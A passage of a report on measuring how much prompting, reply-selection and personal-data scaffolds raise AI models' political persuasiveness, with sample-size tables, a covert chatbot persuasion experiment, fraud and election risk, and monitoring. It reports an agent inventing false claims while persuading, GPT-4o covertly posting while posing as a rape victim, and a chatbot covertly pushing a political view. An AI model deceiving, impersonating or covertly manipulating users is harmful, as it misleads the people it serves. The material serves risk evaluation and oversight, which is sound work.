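| Basic prompt | 8.34 |
| Information prompt | +2.29 |
| Personal data | +0.43 |
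| Reply selection, frontier models | +0.63 |
| Total | 11.69 |

Added together, the three gains put the total 3.35 points, or about 40%, above the basic prompt. If the errors in the three gains are independent, the 3.35 has a margin of error of about 0.65 points. That margin doesn't cover the possibility that the combined gain differs from the sum of the separate gains.

The effects of the information prompt and reply selection may overlap. The prompt fills a conversation with facts, and if every draft is full of facts, the scoring model has less to choose between. People who already almost agree also have little room to move on a scale that ends at 100. But the two additions could also strengthen each other, for instance if the scoring model filters out the irrelevant facts that the prompt encourages. The researchers tested whether reply selection and fine-tuning interact and found no sign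 of it. However, fine-tuning had no clear effect of its own, so this result is weak evidence about how two effective additions would combine.

Simple alternatives to addition give similar answers. If each gain multiplied the total instead of adding to it, the result would be 12.0 points, and if reply selection lost half its benefit when combined with the information prompt, it would be 11.4. Differences between models matter much more. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.76 points averaged over all eight prompts, slightly more than the forecast for the whole combination. In Chen and colleagues' comparison of frontier models, the information prompt made GPT-5 much less persuasive. The sum is therefore useful for planning an experiment, but the experiment is still necessary.

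### How many people the test needs

The number of people depends mainly on the size of the difference and on how much individual results vary. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% level:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² ÷ (difference)²

The standard deviation here is the residual standard deviation, which measures the variation left after the analysis accounts for people's starting opinions. The table assumes it is 20 points. That figure is illustrative, but the margins of error in the comparison between coached debaters and a slowed AI imply a similar value.

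| Difference in points | People per group to detect it | People per group to detect an interaction of that size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.35 (all three additions) | 560 | 1,120 |
| 2.29 (information prompt) | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| 2 | 1,570 | 3,140 |
| 1 | 6,280 | 12,560 |
| 0.63 (reply selection) | 15,800 | 31,600 |
| 0.43 (personal data) | 34,000 | 68,000 |

An evaluator should therefore start by comparing the model with the full combination of scaffolds to the bare model. That comparison takes about 1,120 people in two groups, plus a control group, whereas isolating the effect of personal data would take 68,000. One component that lowers the model's performance could hide the benefit of the others, as the information prompt might have done with GPT-5. Testing two or three different combinations reduces that risk.

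To test whether two additions, such as reply selection and an information prompt, reinforce each other, the evaluator needs four groups: one with neither addition, one with each alone, and one with both. The interaction is the gain from reply selection with the information prompt minus the gain without it. Estimating this takes twice as many people per group as a simple comparison, because it combines four averages, each with its own error. Detecting an interaction of two points would need about 12,560 people in total.

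A smaller version is still worth running, because with 785 people in each of the four groups, an evaluator could detect an average effect of two points for either addition. But the experiment would reliably detect only an interaction of four points or more, which is more than the two additions together are likely to add. A finding of "no significant interaction" would therefore be almost uninformative.

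Picking the best of several scaffolds also biases the result. If five equally good scaffolds are each tested on 1,570 people, chance alone will make the top scorer look about 0.6 points better than it is. The evaluator should test the winner again with new participants and report the second result.

### Controls for length and information

A lobby group has no reason to keep its chatbot's replies short, so the main comparison should let the scaffold use whatever length works best. Comparisons that limit length can help explain a gain and suggest other ways to produce it. For example, if a belief tracker works only by making replies longer, anyone can get the same gain by asking for longer replies.

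Extra groups can separate the effects of reply length and speed from the effect of the facts that the scaffold looks up. One group matches length and speed, and another gives the bare model the same facts. Evaluators should count claims as well as words, because a scaffold can fit more claims into the same number of words. When Hackenburg and colleagues included both counts in the same analysis, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion.

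The versions also need the same honesty rule, and testers have to check whether the model follows it. In three of the settings that Smith and colleagues tested, an agent needed another agent's approval for a flawed proposal. Its prompt told it to persuade without inventing anything, yet 57% of the conversations contained a false claim, compared with 3.5% when it had no instruction to persuade. A gain in persuasion could therefore come from more lying rather than better arguments.

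Refusals need their own line in the results, because a scaffold that reduces them will appear to improve the model's skill.

### Reporting the result

If 1,570 people per group produced exactly the forecast effects, the results would be:

| Measure | Estimate in points | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bare model | 8.3 | 6.9 to 9.7 |
| Best scaffolded system | 11.7 | 10.3 to 13.1 |
| Uplift | 3.4 | 2.0 to 4.8 |

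A company deciding whether a system has crossed a danger threshold should look at the upper end of the scaffolded score, 13.1, rather than the uplift. A model that scores 13 without scaffolding and gains nothing from it is more dangerous than one that scaffolding raises from 3 to 6.

The report should list one-off costs separately from costs per conversation. Both are almost zero for the information prompt. Reply selection has a large one-off cost for the scoring model and a modest cost per conversation for the extra drafts. The one-off cost could disappear if somebody published a scoring model, and an average that combined the two would then be out of date. The report should also list the scaffolds that failed, so that later evaluators can tell whether a method failed or was never tried.

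### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

These scores come from people who agreed to a conversation and gave it their attention. Velez and colleagues tested what happens without that guarantee. They recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use a general-purpose chatbot for everyday tasks. After four weeks of ordinary use, they assigned people at random to one of three groups for eight more weeks:

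- The covert group's chatbot had instructions to argue against the person's view on a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could raise the subject naturally.
- The control group used the unmodified chatbot.
- The third group also used the unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about a basic income in the final survey.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (95% interval 0.000 to 0.069), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations. Support for a proposal to pay $1,500 a month moved by about 1 percentage point in the covert group, which could be chance, and by 21 points after the open conversation.

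The covert chatbot usually had no chance to bring up a basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone to encounter it, and partway through the study they added economic news and suggested topics for all the groups to create more opportunities. The covert chatbot's sentences about a basic income also totaled a median of only 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open chatbot.

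The instructions themselves could work. In a side experiment on the same platform, participants were paid to discuss social media, and a similar prompt made their views of it 0.17 standard deviations more positive. About 60% of that effect remained three weeks later.

The tenfold gap exaggerates the difference between covert and open persuasion, because participants in the open group answered the questions right after their conversation. Some people in the covert group had last read about a basic income weeks earlier, and persuasion fades. Among people who'd had a suitable conversation in the day before the survey, the estimated effect of actually receiving the covert message was 0.14, two fifths of the open conversation's effect. This group wasn't randomly chosen, however.

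People whose usual topics offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose topics offered the fewest, but they weren't clearly more persuaded. A scaffold that only finds more opportunities for the same passing remark may therefore add little persuasion. One that turns the remark into a discussion could add more, but users might notice the attempt. Even the restrained version made people slightly more likely to consider the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

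A determined operator could be more persuasive than this experiment was. It used a single, deliberately cautious prompt and did not select among candidate replies. Participants also knew that they were in a study and that they might see persuasive content. But other features made persuasion easier than usual, because the experiment paid participants to use the chatbot at least ten times a week and few people have firm views on the issue it covered.

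### Does laboratory persuasion matter outside?

Several writers had already argued that laboratory results exaggerate the danger. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, the social scientist Felix Simon (2026) argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looks for effects in that year's US midterm elections and finds none. One campaign's chatbots got replies from only 1.7% of the voters they texted. Republican groups accounted for about 90% of spending on AI-generated advertising, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

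The reply rate is the most useful of these figures. The election results are weak evidence, because nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements, and advertisements made with AI don't show how well AI persuades in conversation. Tadepalli also cites the failure of foreign influence operations that OpenAI uncovered, but these may be less skilful than the ones it missed.

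*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) also gives more weight to the lack of visible effects, and places AI's overall persuasive ability between an average person's and an average professional's. But it cites evidence that tests can also underestimate a model. In OpenAI's own test, hired raters put GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of those on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. When researchers in Zurich secretly let GPT-4o post on that forum, it reached about the 98th percentile of users, sometimes while posing as people with relevant experiences, such as a rape victim. The two percentiles measure different things, so the gap is only suggestive. Still, a test that forbids a model to lie about its identity will not measure how much those lies would add to its persuasiveness.

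If the 1.7% of people who reply to a campaign's texts respond like the survey participants, the basic prompt's average effect over everyone contacted is 1.7% of 8.34, or 0.14 points. The full scaffold raises that to 0.20. Doubling the number of replies while keeping the basic prompt would raise it to 0.28. A campaign should therefore care more about an addition that gets people to reply than about one that argues better, but a test that begins once the conversation has started can't measure an addition's effect on replies.

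Distrust of the AI can also cancel a scaffold's gain. In an experiment with 2,144 Americans, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told some participants that ChatGPT was biased against their party before it tried to correct a misconception they held about economic policy. The short warning reduced persuasion by 28%, as people argued back more. A 28% loss would reduce the forecast from 11.69 points to 8.42, almost exactly the basic prompt's score. Political opponents would have good reason to issue such warnings during a campaign.

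AI can also be compared with existing methods by cost. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, count both whether people receive a message and whether they accept it. They estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with chatbots and $100 with traditional campaigning. If a free scaffold persuaded 40% more of the people it reached, the chatbot cost would fall to between $34 and $54. But Hedrih (2026), summarizing the study in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, notes that traditional methods currently scale better. A lower cost per voter therefore doesn't mean that a campaign could reach enough voters to change a result.

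None of this is very reassuring about fraud. A political campaign has to persuade a large share of the public, while a fraudster can ignore the 98% who don't reply and profit from a few who do. Victims also don't need to stay persuaded for months, because they lose their money long before the effect fades. Evaluators should therefore multiply persuasive effect by reach for elections, but estimate the number of victims and their losses for fraud.

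### Fixed margins, repeated tests and monitoring

A company can't test scaffolds that nobody has invented, but it could allow for them with a fixed safety margin. It might assume, for example, that later scaffolds will add 40% to the bare model's score, and treat the model as dangerous if the higher figure crosses the company's threshold. This method is simple and can be used before release.

But the right margin depends heavily on the model and the task. Reply selection helped the small Llama model far more than it helped frontier models, and o3 gained far more from seeing a program's beliefs in MindGames than any margin based on political conversations would allow. A margin measured on one version of a model may also not suit the next, since a single update to GPT-4o added more than the 3.35 points forecast for all three additions combined. A fixed margin is reasonable when the company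 has recently measured uplift on the same model and outcome and expects only small improvements, but it fails when a new kind of scaffold removes whatever was limiting the model.

Repeated testing replaces the guess with measurements. A company could test again whenever it updates the model, when a new scaffold becomes popular, or when prices fall enough to make an expensive one affordable. A fixed date for the next test is a useful backstop, since private groups don't announce the scaffolds they build.

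Testers should compare each result with the original score and the danger threshold. An experiment designed to detect a two-point difference will probably miss a one-point improvement, so if each test compares the system only with its predecessor, four such improvements could pass unnoticed. Repeated tests also raise the chance of a false alarm. If that chance is 5% in each test, it is about one in three across eight tests, which is another reason to confirm a surprising result with new participants.

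Repeated testing fails when the company can't act on the results. A company can add safeguards to a hosted model or withdraw it, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Repeated testing also fails if evaluators keep running the same scaffolds, because they learn only that the old methods haven't improved.

Monitoring can reveal scaffolds that evaluators never thought of, and it can measure reach, which survey experiments can't. Velez and colleagues recommend measuring how often persuasive content reaches users in ordinary use. They cite Anthropic figures showing that about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked whom to vote for. An increase in such conversations would make a model with the same persuasion score more dangerous.

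Outsiders can monitor public chatbots too. Covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so auditors can send the same questions every week and look for a shift towards one side. This would be a good check on a company that secretly changes its own chatbot's instructions. It wouldn't catch a lobby group's bot that contacts only selected residents, or a bot that starts persuading only after a week of small talk.

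A company that plans to publish a model's weights has to rely on a pre-release test and a generous margin. It could improve that test by first offering the model as a hosted service for several months. Outside developers would build scaffolds for it, and the company could watch how people use them and test the strongest before deciding whether to publish the weights.
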